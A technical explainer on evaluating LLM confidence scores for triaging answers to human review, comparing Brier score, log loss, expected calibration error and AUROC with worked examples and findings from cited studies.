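# How to evaluate LLM confidence for triage: proper scoring rules, calibration and AUROC

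## What must a confidence score do when it decides which answers people check?

Large language models (LLMs) now answer questions in bulk about company filings, patient records, contracts and social media posts. Some of the answers are wrong, and there are usually too many answers for people to check them all. One remedy is to give each answer a confidence score, a number that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be correct. Triage means using these scores to decide which answers a person reviews, and in what order.

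*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested triage on FinQA, a set of questions that financial analysts wrote about excerpts from S&P 500 companies' filings. A typical question requires two or three figures from the excerpt and a calculation, such as a growth rate. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got 69.9% of about 6,100 questions right. If reviewers have time to check one answer in five, they catch 20% of the errors by choosing at random. They catch 37% if they rank the answers by P(True), a common confidence score explained below, and 45% if they rank them by a classifier trained on the model's internal activations. In a thousand answers with roughly 301 errors, 200 reviews would therefore find 60 errors at random, 111 with P(True) and 135 with the classifier.

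Answers below the cut reach the user unchecked. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures the share of all wrong answers that no reviewer sees. With B reviews and W wrong answers, and B smaller than W, that share is at least 1 − B/W. In the FinQA case, the minimum is about 0.34, and the classifier left 0.55 of the wrong answers unreviewed.

Park and colleagues point out that finding an error does not always fix it. A reviewer can correct a misread number from the source table, but an overstated conclusion may have no obvious correction. Under the usual measures of confidence, every error that a reviewer sees counts as fixed. On their benchmark of 720 answers, two review queues left almost the same share of errors unreviewed (60.5% and 60.0%), but after repairs 88% of the errors remained under one queue and 72% under the other. The errors were artificial, and preset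 rules rather than human reviewers determined which ones were repairable, so the gap may be larger or smaller in real work.

### Quotas and thresholds

The FinQA test used a quota rule, in which people review the K least confident answers and reviewer capacity sets K. For disaster management, dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Confidence-based Check Set Selection*, had four LLMs label tweets, for instance as useful or not useful for humanitarian aid. A disaster manager received the 20% of labels with the lowest confidence, an estimate of how many the manager's staff had time to check. With three of the models, this selection beat a random one of the same size for every disaster tested, and with the fourth it did so for all but one. The researchers broke ties in confidence at the cut-off at random.

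Only the order of the scores matters under a quota rule. Scores of 0.99 and 0.95 lead to the same reviews as scores of 0.6 and 0.2.

A threshold rule instead sends people every answer whose confidence falls below a fixed value. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) describes one for legal questions, where a second LLM grades each answer. An answer with a correctness score of 1 and a relevance score of at least 0.80 passes without review, and the rest go to legal experts. On a second dataset the relevance cut-off was 0.85, so a relevance score of 0.82 would have been high enough on the first dataset but not on the second. A threshold rule doesn't fix the workload in advance, so experts can receive far more answers from a batch of hard questions than from a batch of easy ones.

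People can also set the threshold from costs, but then the score has to be a probability. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, give the rule for systems that output an answer with an uncertainty: accept the answer if its expected cost is no higher than the cost of rejecting it. If an undetected error costs 1 and a review costs 0.1, people should review every answer whose probability of being correct is below 0.9. If answers scored 0.95 were right only half the time, this rule would wrongly accept them, however well the scores ranked the answers.

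### Ranking, probability and accuracy

Triage therefore depends on whether the scores rank the likely errors first, and on whether they are probabilities that someone can compare with a cost. It also depends on the model's accuracy, which is not a property of the confidence score but determines how many errors there are to catch.

Wang's figures show how far accuracy and ranking can diverge. Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, answered 60.1% of nearly the same questions correctly. At a quota of 20%, the classifier caught 38% of its errors, or about 152 per thousand answers, more than the 135 it caught for Qwen3-8B. But 247 errors per thousand still got through, against 166 for Qwen3-8B, so a team that counted only the errors its reviewers found would pick the worse system.

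The difference between ranking and probability matters even to a team that never uses a threshold. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) used the records of 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. At each change of treatment, GPT-5-mini decided whether a new line of therapy had begun and rated from 0 to 10 how likely a clinician was to agree. It gave a rating of 8 or higher in 96% of its decisions.

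Although the scores were bunched together, they still helped rank patients for review. In simulated reviews that started with the lowest-scoring patients, clinicians would have had to read 62.2% of the records before the share of patients with an undetected error fell to 5%, compared with 81.9% in random order. Much of the gain came from reviewing patients with long histories first, rather than from the model's judgement of single decisions. These patients tended to have lower scores because each patient's score was the product of the scores for all of that patient's decisions.

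The scores did worse as probabilities. In a real project the team can't observe the errors in unread records, so it has to estimate them by adding up the probabilities of error. With GPT-5-mini's own scores, the estimate was too high throughout and did not fall below 5% until clinicians had read 84% of the records, 21 percentage points later than the true figure. Oni and colleagues also built a score from how often clinicians had overturned similar decisions earlier in the review. This score cut the reading needed to 44.6% and gave a closer estimate of the remaining error. The estimate was still cautious, typically reaching 5% after 56% of the records, while the true figure reached it after 42%.

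### Where the confidence comes from

An LLM has no single built-in confidence score. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than a hundred methods for extracting a score, but most triage studies use a few basic sources.

The simplest confidence score is a number requested in the prompt, as in the tweet and cancer studies. This method works with any model, including those available only through a commercial service. The wording of the prompt affects the result.

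As an LLM writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. Longer answers have smaller products, so researchers often take the T-th root of the product for an answer of T tokens. However, the result describes a particular wording. "10 cents" and "$0.10" are the same answer, but its probability is split between the two wordings.

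P(True) is the model's probability that its answer is true. A new prompt contains the question, the model's answer and a request to judge whether the answer is correct. The score is the probability of "True" relative to "False" as the next token. Computing it takes one more pass through the model.

Another source of confidence is agreement between sampled answers, measured by running the same question several times and counting how many answers match. Wang used eight samples, so this source needs more compute than the other basic sources. Unanimous agreement was still weak evidence that an answer was correct. On 19% of all the FinQA questions, Qwen3-8B gave the same wrong answer in all eight samples.

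Finally, a trained predictor learns from labelled examples to separate correct answers from wrong ones. Wang's classifier does this using the model's internals. Other predictors use outside signals that are easy to obtain. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports a logistic regression on seven such signals, including the size of the majority among sampled answers and the length of the output. On 100 questions, of which the system had answered 62 correctly, the more confident half contained 47 correct answers. The other half, which could go to human review, held 35 of the 38 errors. This split is impressive, but the set of questions is very small.

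These sources can disagree about the same answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model may have good token probabilities and poor stated confidence, or the reverse, so an evaluation should name which source it tested. They looked through the public reports for recent releases from nine model families and found dozens of benchmark results but no figures on whether confidence matched accuracy, though they say they may have missed isolated cases.

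### What the score forecasts

All the standard measures need a confidence score and a correct-or-wrong label for each answer. The score is a forecast of whether the answer is correct. Two weather forecasters predict the same rain, but two LLMs that answer the same thousand questions get different ones right, and each model's confidence is about its own answers. If one model does better on some measure, its confidence may be better, or its answers may be easier to forecast because nearly all of them are right. The cleanest comparison keeps the answers fixed and changes only the confidence.

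The label also depends on the grader. Liang and colleagues note that papers often don't state their test of correctness, and that some require the exact wording while others accept the same meaning. Wang accepted numerical answers within 2% of the answer key and allowed for differences of scale, such as 12% against 0.12. Between 58% and 61% of the correct FinQA answers counted as correct only because of this allowance. A literal grader would have marked them wrong, which would have changed every measure of confidence even though the answers and scores were the same.

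### Ten answers, three signals

A small example shows how much the choice of measure matters. One model gives ten answers, seven correct and three wrong. Three confidence signals, A, B and C, each score every answer.

| Signal | Confidence | Answers with this score | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| B | 0.99 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| B | 0.95 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 0.80 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
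| C | 0.50 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Signal A's score of 0.7 exactly matches the share of correct answers, but it doesn't help identify which ones are correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also use this case. Signal B separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but its scores are badly wrong as probabilities, since none of the answers scored 0.95 is correct. Signal C's scores are close to the actual shares of correct answers, but they only partly separate right answers from wrong ones.

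If reviewers have time to check only three answers, signal B ranks the three errors first, so they find all of them. Signal A gives all ten answers the same score, so reviewers have to pick at random and find 0.9 errors on average. Signal C gives four answers the lowest score, 0.5, and checking three of those finds 1.5 errors on average. If reviewers instead check every answer that scores below 0.9, they check none under signal B and miss all three errors, while under A and C they check all ten answers.

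Three common measures each rank the signals differently. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence.

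| Measure | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | C | A | B |
| AUROC | B | C | A |
| ECE | A | C | B |

Each signal ranks first on one measure. Signal B is the only one that lets reviewers find every error in three reviews, but it ranks last on the other two measures.

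## What do the Brier and logarithmic scores reward?

Both scores began as ways to grade forecasters. Glenn Brier proposed his in 1950 for weather forecasts, such as a 70% chance of rain. Meteorologists could already check such forecasts in groups. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability and shows how often it rained in each group. Brier's score turned this comparison into one number. I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score, also known as log loss, in 1952. In 1971 Leonard Savage analysed such scores as a way to get people to state the probabilities they really hold, and a 2007 paper by Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery is the standard reference for the modern theory.

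A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. People who evaluate LLMs use scores to choose between prompts, sources of confidence and recalibration methods (ways of mapping raw confidence scores to probabilities). A rule that isn't proper can reward exaggerated confidence and lead them to choose the options that produce it.

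### Why the true probability scores best

Suppose an answer is correct with probability q and has a confidence score of r. An LLM's answer is already right or wrong, so q here means the share of correct answers among those that look the same on the available information. The Brier penalty is (1 − r)² if the answer is correct and r² if it is wrong. The expected penalty is therefore

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = r² − 2qr + q = (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

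The confidence score r does not affect q(1 − q), and (r − q)² is zero only when r equals q, so the Brier score is strictly proper. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) uses the same formula to show that a small error adds little to the expected score. Confidence that is 0.1 too high or too low adds 0.01, whatever the true probability.

The logarithmic penalty is −ln r for a correct answer and −ln(1 − r) for a wrong one, where ln is the natural logarithm. Its expected value is −q ln r − (1 − q) ln(1 − r), and the slope of this expression as r changes is

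(r − q) / (r(1 − r)).

The slope of the expected penalty is negative when r is below q and positive when r is above it, so the expected penalty has its only minimum at r = q. Log loss is therefore strictly proper too.

Absolute error, the distance between confidence and correctness, rewards extreme reports rather than honest ones. If an answer has probability q of being correct and the model reports confidence r, the expected error is q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r, or q + (1 − 2q)r, which is a straight line in r. The best report is therefore 1 if q is above 0.5 and 0 if q is below 0.5. For an answer with a 70% chance of being correct, an honest report of 0.7 has an expected error of 0.42, while a report of 1 has an expected error of 0.30.

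On the ten answers introduced earlier, signal B has an absolute error of 0.292, signal C 0.380 and signal A 0.420. Assigning all ten answers a confidence of 1 would produce an error of 0.300, lower than A's or C's, although identical confidences would not help reviewers choose which answers to check. Squaring the error fixes this. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) shows that the square is the only power of the error that gives a proper score.

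### Three parts of the Brier score

The Brier score combines several properties of a confidence signal. Allan Murphy separated them in 1973, refining his own and Frederick Sanders's earlier work.

Put all answers with the same confidence r into one group, and let s be the share of them that are correct. Within a group, the average Brier penalty is (r − s)² + s(1 − s), by the same algebra as in the proof above. Averaging over all answers gives

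Brier = average of (r − s)² + average of s(1 − s).

The average of s over all answers is p, the overall share correct. The average of s(1 − s) is therefore p minus the average of s². Since the average of (s − p)² equals the average of s² minus p², the result is

Brier = average of (r − s)² − average of (s − p)² + p(1 − p).

The average of (r − s)² is the calibration term, which is zero when every confidence value r matches the share s of correct answers at that value. The average of (s − p)² is the resolution, which is high when the share of correct answers differs a lot between groups. It is subtracted because higher resolution improves the score. The remaining term, p(1 − p), depends only on the model's accuracy p, so it is the same for every confidence signal on the same answers.

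| Signal | Calibration term | Resolution | p(1 − p) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.2708 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.2708 |
| C | 0.0007 | 0.0267 | 0.21 | 0.184 |

Signal B has the highest resolution possible on these answers because one of its groups is entirely correct and the other entirely wrong. Its resolution cancels p(1 − p) exactly, leaving only the calibration term. Nearly all of that term comes from the three wrong answers at 0.95, which each have a penalty of 0.9025 and together add 0.27075 to the average. Signal A avoids such penalties by giving every answer 0.7. Its resolution is zero, but so is its calibration error, which is enough to give it a better score than B.

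Replacing signal B's 0.99 with 1 and its 0.95 with 0 lowers its Brier score to zero. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) writes the Brier score as calibration plus refinement, where refinement is p(1 − p) minus resolution, and shows that refinement is the lowest score anyone can reach by assigning a new number to each confidence value. Refinement is 0 for B, 0.183 for C and 0.21 for A, so B has the best achievable score of the three, contrary to what the raw scores suggest. These figures are optimistic because the new numbers are chosen using the labels of the same ten answers on which they are scored. A real recalibration has to learn its mapping from separate labelled data.

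### Where resolution can mislead

High resolution doesn't guarantee a useful review order. Suppose signal B were reversed, with 0.95 on the seven correct answers and 0.99 on the three wrong ones. The groups would still separate right from wrong perfectly, so the resolution would still be 0.21. But reviewers who started with the least confident answers would check all seven correct answers before reaching an error. The Brier score would worsen only slightly, from 0.271 to 0.296.

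Another problem is that P(True) and token probabilities have many decimal places and rarely take the same value twice. Grouping by exact value then puts each answer in its own group, where the share correct is either 0 or 1, so even random numbers appear to have perfect resolution. Evaluators have to pool nearby scores to get a meaningful split, and the result depends on how they pool them.

Prati and Johari describe a version that needs no preset bins, building on work that Timo Dimitriadis, Tilmann Gneiting and Alexander Jordan published in 2021. It uses isotonic regression, which estimates the share of correct answers at each score while requiring that this share never fall as the score rises. For the reversed signal, whose higher scores go with wrong answers, the best estimate that meets this requirement is 0.7 for every answer, so the resolution is zero. This version is more informative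 for triage because triage needs scores that rank likely errors below likely correct answers.

### When one signal contains more information than another

Signal B contains everything a reviewer could learn from signal C. In the early 1980s, Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg formalized this idea by calling one forecast sufficient for another if someone who sees only the first can imitate the second by adding suitable randomness. To imitate C, a person who sees a B score of 0.99 would report 0.8 with probability 5/7 and 0.5 otherwise. For a B score of 0.95, they would report 0.8 with probability 1/3 and 0.5 otherwise. On average, this gives the same counts of correct and wrong answers at 0.8 and 0.5 as C does. Nobody could imitate B from C this way. When both forecasts are calibrated, DeGroot and Fienberg call the one that can imitate the other at least as refined as the other.

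Bröcker (2008) shows in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that Murphy's decomposition works for every strictly proper score, including for outcomes with more than two categories. DeGroot and Fienberg had already derived a similar result for yes/no outcomes. Bröcker also proves that a sufficient forecast has at least as much resolution as the forecast it can simulate, under any strictly proper score.

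The proof covers only resolution, not the total score. Bröcker notes that poor calibration can outweigh an advantage in resolution, so a forecast can get a worse total score than another that could be simulated from it, as signal B does.

Log loss splits the same way, with each squared distance replaced by the extra log loss from reporting one probability when another is true. For a group with confidence r and accuracy s, the extra loss in the calibration term is s ln(s/r) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − r)). The part that depends only on overall accuracy p becomes −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), the log loss from giving every answer a confidence of p.

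| Signal | Calibration term | Resolution | Accuracy part | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.611 | 0.611 |
| B | 0.906 | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0.906 |
| C | 0.002 | 0.063 | 0.611 | 0.550 |

The order is the same as for the Brier score, and for the same reason. Signal B again loses everything through calibration.

### How the two scores punish confident errors

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most on wrong answers with high confidence.

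| Confidence in a wrong answer | Brier penalty | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.980 | 4.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

The Brier penalty for a wrong answer cannot exceed 1, so it barely changes once confidence is above 0.99. The log penalty grows by 2.3 with each nine added to the confidence (for example, from 0.99 to 0.999), and a single wrong answer at a confidence of 1 makes the average log penalty infinite.

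LLM confidence scores often reach 1. In Wang's FinQA test, Qwen3-8B gave the same wrong answer in every sample on 19% of questions, so using the share of matching samples as a probability would produce an infinite log loss. A common workaround is to cap confidence just below 1, but the choice of cap can then determine the result. These unanimous errors alone would add 1.31 to the average log loss with a cap of 0.999 and 2.62 with a cap of 0.999999, while adding about 0.19 to the Brier score in both cases. A log loss for stated confidence or sample agreement therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports the cap.

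Because of these penalties, the two scores can rank two imperfect signals differently. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are correct. One signal gives every answer a confidence of 0.99, and another gives every answer 0.75.

| Confidence for every answer | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.098 | 0.470 |
| 0.75 | 0.113 | 0.398 |
| 0.90 (the true share) | 0.090 | 0.325 |

Both scores rank 0.90 first, as strict properness requires, but properness doesn't determine the order of the other two. The Brier score ranks 0.99 second because it is closer to 0.90 than 0.75 is, and only the distance matters. Log loss ranks 0.75 second because the signal at 0.99 incurs a penalty of 4.61 for each wrong answer. Hoessly discusses a more extreme case, an event with a true probability of 10%. A forecast of 0 has an expected Brier score of 0.1, which is better than the 0.1125 for a forecast of 25%,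 although many people would consider it worse to rule the event out. Log loss also ranks the forecast of 0 as worse, because its expected penalty is infinite.

Two proper scores can rank forecasts differently even when the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Foster and Hart construct two such forecasts that the Brier score and the spherical score, another proper score, rank differently. The Brier score and log loss can also disagree in this way. Signals X and Y below are both calibrated, and both describe a thousand answers, 900 of them correct.

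| Signal | Confidence | Answers with this score | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.947 | 950 | 900 | 50 |
| X | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Y | 0.975 | 880 | 858 | 22 |
| Y | 0.35 | 120 | 42 | 78 |

X has the better Brier score (0.0474 against 0.0488), and Y has the better log loss (0.181 against 0.196). Neither signal can be reproduced from the other, and Bröcker expects the ranking in such cases to depend on the choice of score. The ranking also depends on how many answers people can review. Fifty reviews cover 50 errors with X and about 33 with Y, while 120 reviews cover about 54 with X and 78 with Y.

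Log loss is also more sensitive than the Brier score to small differences near 0 and 1. If the true probability is 0.99 and the confidence is 0.95, the excess expected log loss is 0.025. If the true probability is 0.55 and the confidence is 0.51, the excess is only 0.003. The Brier excess is 0.0016 in both cases. If an undetected error costs a hundred times as much as a review, the review threshold is 0.99, so the difference between 0.95 and 0.99 can decide whether someone reviews an answer. The Brier score gives such differences little weight because every proper score in effect averages the loss from review decisions over different review costs, and the Brier score weights those costs equally.

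### Comparing models with different accuracy

A signal that assigns every answer the model's overall accuracy, p, has a Brier score of p(1 − p). The score is 0.21 for a model that is right 70% of the time, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.02 at 98%. Lower scores are better, so a constant signal on the 90% model beats signal C on the 70% model, with less than half its score, even though C helps reviewers and the constant doesn't. In Wang's test, a constant signal would have scored 0.210 for Qwen3-8B and 0.240 for Llama-3.1-8B, so Qwen3-8B would have had the better score without any measurement of its confidence.

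In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) compared predictors of success across 41 LLMs. Each predictor saw only the question and estimated the probability that a given LLM would answer it correctly. An LLM that always fails is perfectly predictable, so a predictor that always estimates 0 gets a perfect Brier score for it. The researchers therefore consider raw Brier scores inconvenient for comparisons across LLMs.

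The usual correction is the Brier skill score, which measures the improvement over the constant signal:

skill = 1 − Brier / (p(1 − p)).

A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 matches the constant and a negative value is worse than the constant. On the ten answers, A has a skill of 0, B of −0.29 and C of 0.12. In Murphy's split, skill is resolution minus the calibration term, all divided by p(1 − p), so it is positive only if the signal gains more from separating the answers than it loses through poor calibration.

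Pacchiardi and colleagues use a different correction, which Robert Winkler proposed in 1994. For each answer, it subtracts the actual signal's penalty from the constant signal's penalty, then divides the difference by (1 − p)² if the confidence is above p and by p² otherwise. Perfect confidence again scores 1 and the constant 0. On the ten answers, signal C scores 0.14 and B scores −0.68, much worse than B's skill score. B's confidence is always above 0.7, so the correction divides the differences for its mistakes by 0.09 rather than 0.49. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions from many subjects, none of the predictors scored above 0 for the LLMs with low accuracy, so they were no better than knowing how often those models were right.

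Neither correction makes all data sets comparable, because some outcomes are harder to predict than others even at the same error rate. Hoessly simulated two sets of outcomes with an average probability of 50%. In one, the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and forecasts with random errors of up to 0.2 had a median Brier score of 0.179. In the other, the probabilities were closer to 0.5, and even exact forecasts scored worse, at 0.200.

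The best possible skill score can also be low. In another of Hoessly's simulations, based on a model of who smokes in a US health survey, forecasts that matched each person's true probability had a median Brier score of 0.168. With 26.3% smokers, this is a skill score of 0.13. The limit is less strict for LLM answers, since a checker with the source documents could in principle establish whether an answer is right. But you can't tell from a low skill score alone whether the signal is poor or the available information is too limited.

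Published Brier scores also take different forms. Brier's original version adds up the squared errors for all possible outcomes. For a yes/no outcome, this doubles the score, so signal A would score 0.42 instead of 0.21. On multiple-choice questions, this version uses the probabilities of all the options, whereas triage needs a probability only for the answer the model chose.

Confusing the sum and mean forms of the Brier score can cause large errors. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (Ahmadian, 2026) examines a method that adds a penalty to the Brier score whenever a classifier picks the wrong class. Its inventors calculated the penalty for the sum over classes, but their code adds it to the mean. This makes the penalty tens to hundreds of times larger than the method needs, depending on the number of classes.

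### Why a lower Brier score does not mean better calibration

Brier scores between 0 and 1 are not degrees of calibration, although the Brier score often appears in lists of calibration measures. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) states that lower scores mean that a model is well calibrated. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes 0 as perfect calibration and 1 as complete miscalibration, though it adds that the score also reflects accuracy. These descriptions are correct at the two extremes, because a score of 0 requires every confidence value to match the outcome and a score of 1 requires every value to be as wrong as possible.

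Hoessly lists this among five common misreadings of the score, and the ten answers show why it is wrong. Signal A is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. A signal that gave 0.75 to the seven correct answers and 0.25 to the three wrong ones would score better, at 0.0625, only because of its resolution. Its calibration would be worse, because every answer at 0.75 is correct and every answer at 0.25 is wrong.

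A drop in the Brier score comes entirely from the calibration term when the confidence scores change but the same groups of answers still share a score, because resolution and accuracy then stay the same. This is the case when a team compares raw confidence scores with recalibrated ones on the same answers, provided the recalibration doesn't merge different scores into one.

Even then, the Brier score doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low. Hoessly simulated forecasts that were 0.1 too high throughout and others that were 0.1 too high or too low at random. Both had a median Brier score of 0.176, but the average forecast was about 0.095 too high in the first simulation and on target in the second. If confidence is always too high, a team with a review threshold will review too few cases, so it should also compare average confidence with accuracy. For signal B, average confidence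 is 0.978 and accuracy is 0.7.

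## What does calibration error show, and what does it miss?

Comparing average confidence with accuracy is a crude check, because confidence that is too high on some answers can cancel confidence that is too low on others. Expected calibration error (ECE) makes the same comparison separately for answers with similar confidence. An evaluator cuts the scale from 0 to 1 into bins, often ten of equal width, and puts each answer in the bin that contains its confidence. Then

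ECE = sum over bins of (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|,

where N is the number of answers, n_b the number in bin b, acc_b the share of those that are correct and conf_b their average confidence. Mahdi Pakdaman Naeini, Gregory Cooper and Milos Hauskrecht proposed the measure in 2015, and a 2017 paper by Chuan Guo and colleagues made it the usual one for neural networks.

A reliability diagram plots the same numbers, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A calibrated signal lies on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. In the rain forecasts from 1920 that Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce, it rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%. That point lies a little above the diagonal, so those forecasts were slightly too low.

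Two variants use the same bins. Maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, so a bin with very few answers can determine it. Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares the gaps, averages them with the same weights and takes the square root. If each bin holds a single confidence value, the square of the RMS calibration error is the calibration term of the Brier score.

With one bin for each distinct confidence value, the ten answers give these results:

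| Signal | ECE | Maximum | RMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.292 | 0.95 | 0.520 |
| C | 0.020 | 0.033 | 0.026 |

Signal B's seven correct answers at 0.99 have a gap of 0.01, and its three wrong answers at 0.95 have a gap of 0.95. Its ECE is therefore 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.292.

Signal A gets a perfect ECE with a constant that doesn't help a reviewer choose which answers to check. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, anyone can push ECE towards zero by predicting the overall accuracy for every answer. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the constant also hides an obvious pattern. Every answer has a confidence of 0.8, 80% are correct, and the other 20% all confuse minutes with hours. ECE is zero, yet a reviewer who knew about the confusion could find every error. A low ECE therefore doesn't show that a signal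 is useful for triage, and signal B may still be useful despite its high ECE.

### Why the estimate is unreliable

With ten equal-width bins, all of signal B's answers fall in the bin from 0.9 to 1. Their average confidence is 0.978 and their accuracy is 0.7, so ECE drops from 0.292 to 0.278 and the maximum error from 0.95 to 0.278. The reliability diagram then has only one point, which hides the fact that one group of answers is entirely right and the other entirely wrong. Swapping B's two scores would send reviewers to the correct answers first, yet it lowers the ten-bin ECE further, to 0.262.

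Merging bins can lower ECE but never raise it, because gaps in opposite directions cancel. If each of the 1920 rain forecasts sat in the middle of its range, their ECE would be 0.049 with either ten or five bins, but 0.032 with two.

Small samples have the opposite effect and make ECE too high. Ten answers that each have a 70% chance of being correct and a confidence of 0.7 are perfectly calibrated. But exactly seven will be correct in only 27% of such samples, and ECE counts a deviation in either direction as error. The average ECE is 0.11 for ten answers, 0.037 for a hundred and 0.012 for a thousand. Narrower bins increase this bias because they contain fewer answers. With one answer per bin, ECE becomes the mean absolute difference between confidence and correctness (1 or 0), which is 0.42 for answers like signal A's.

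ECE can also jump when confidence barely changes. Suppose signal A's confidence rose from 0.7 to 0.701 on its seven correct answers and fell from 0.7 to 0.699 on its three wrong ones. With one bin per value, or with ten equal-width bins, which have an edge at 0.7, ECE would rise from 0 to 0.419. Yet reviewers could now find every error by checking only the three answers with the lowest confidence.

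### Proposed repairs

Ananya Kumar, Percy Liang and Tengyu Ma recommended a debiased estimate in 2019. It starts from the squared gap in a bin and subtracts the amount that chance alone would add on average. For n answers with confidence r and a share s correct, the estimate is

(r − s)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

If eight of ten answers at 0.7 are correct, the corrected squared error is 0.01 − 0.16/9, or about −0.008. Single estimates can be negative because they average to zero over many samples of calibrated answers. The correction applies to the squared error and can't recover differences lost by averaging over a wide bin.

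Adaptive binning sets the bin edges so that each bin holds about the same number of answers. This helps with LLMs, whose confidence scores tend to bunch near the top. If 960 of 1,000 answers have a confidence of at least 0.8, the lower eight of ten equal-width bins hold only 40 answers in total. Ten equal-count bins would hold 100 each, though an evaluator has to split tied scores arbitrarily or let the bins become uneven. In 2022, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues proposed adding equal-count bins for as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next.

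Smooth calibration error uses weights instead of bins. It gives each answer a weight between −1 and 1 that depends on the answer's confidence and cannot change faster than the confidence does. It then multiplies each weight by correctness minus confidence and averages the products. The error is the largest average that any such weighting produces. Since 0.699 and 0.701 must have almost the same weight, the altered signal A has a smooth error below 0.001, although its ECE is 0.419.

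In 2023 Jarosław Błasiok, Parikshit Gopalan, Lunjia Hu and Preetum Nakkiran related this measure to the distance from calibration, the smallest average change in confidence that would make a signal perfectly calibrated. They proved that if either quantity is small, so is the other. For signal B both are 0.278. Moving every score to 0.7 is one way to make that smallest change, but it turns B into A and removes the ranking that made B useful.

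### Do calibration measures reward honesty?

Suppose a model gives five answers that each have a 90% chance of being correct and five that each have a 50% chance, and it reports those probabilities as its confidence. Its expected ECE on these ten answers is 0.153. If it reported 0.7 for all ten, its expected ECE would fall to 0.100, because chance gaps between confidence and accuracy tend to be smaller when the answers are pooled. An evaluator who chose the lower ECE would therefore usually choose the constant 0.7, which can't distinguish the more reliable answers from the less reliable ones.

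In a 2024 study of forecasts made one after another, Nika Haghtalab, Mingda Qiao, Kunhe Yang and Eric Zhao called a calibration measure truthful if a forecaster can't score much better by reporting anything other than the real probabilities. They showed that existing measures can be far from truthful. Their alternative computes smooth calibration error on a random subset of the forecasts, which makes honest reports optimal up to a constant factor.

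For a fixed batch of answers, squaring the total error (the sum of confidence minus correctness) removes the advantage of pooling. In the example, the expected square is 0.45 for the five safer answers and 1.25 for the other five. For all ten together it is 1.70, which equals the two values added together. In 2025, Jason Hartline, Lunjia Hu and Yifan Wu used this property to build a measure whose expected score can't be improved by misreporting confidence. It averages the error over all the ways to cut the confidence scale into two bins.

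Another group of measures counts only the miscalibration that would harm a decision. Kleinberg et al. (2023) proposed U-calibration, which measures the most that any decision-maker with bounded payoffs could lose by trusting the forecasts instead of always taking the single action that would have been best across all cases. Hu and Wu (2024) use a harder comparison, measuring the most that any such decision-maker could gain by recalibrating the forecasts first.

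If the only decision is whether to accept or review an answer, and an undetected error has a penalty of 1, Hu and Wu's loss for signal B is 0.285 per answer. This loss occurs when a review has a penalty of 0.05, the lowest penalty at which a person who trusts B accepts the three wrong answers. The loss is at most 0.02 for C and zero for A.

A still gets a perfect score under each of these repairs, because it is perfectly calibrated and any measure of calibration must give a perfectly calibrated signal a perfect score.

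### What recalibration can change

Temperature scaling recalibrates confidence with one number, T. It divides the log-odds of the confidence r, ln(r/(1 − r)), by T and converts the result back to a probability. Temperatures above 1 pull confidence towards 0.5, so a temperature of 2 turns 0.99 into 0.91. Temperatures below 1 push it towards 0 or 1. The fitted T is the one that gives the lowest log loss on the labelled answers.

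Platt scaling fits a slope and an offset, so it can also shift all the scores up or down. John Platt designed it for scores that were not probabilities. Silva Filho and colleagues warn that fitting a logistic curve directly to probabilities can spoil scores that were already calibrated, because no logistic curve leaves probabilities unchanged. Fitting the curve to the log-odds instead avoids this, as does beta calibration, a three-parameter version.

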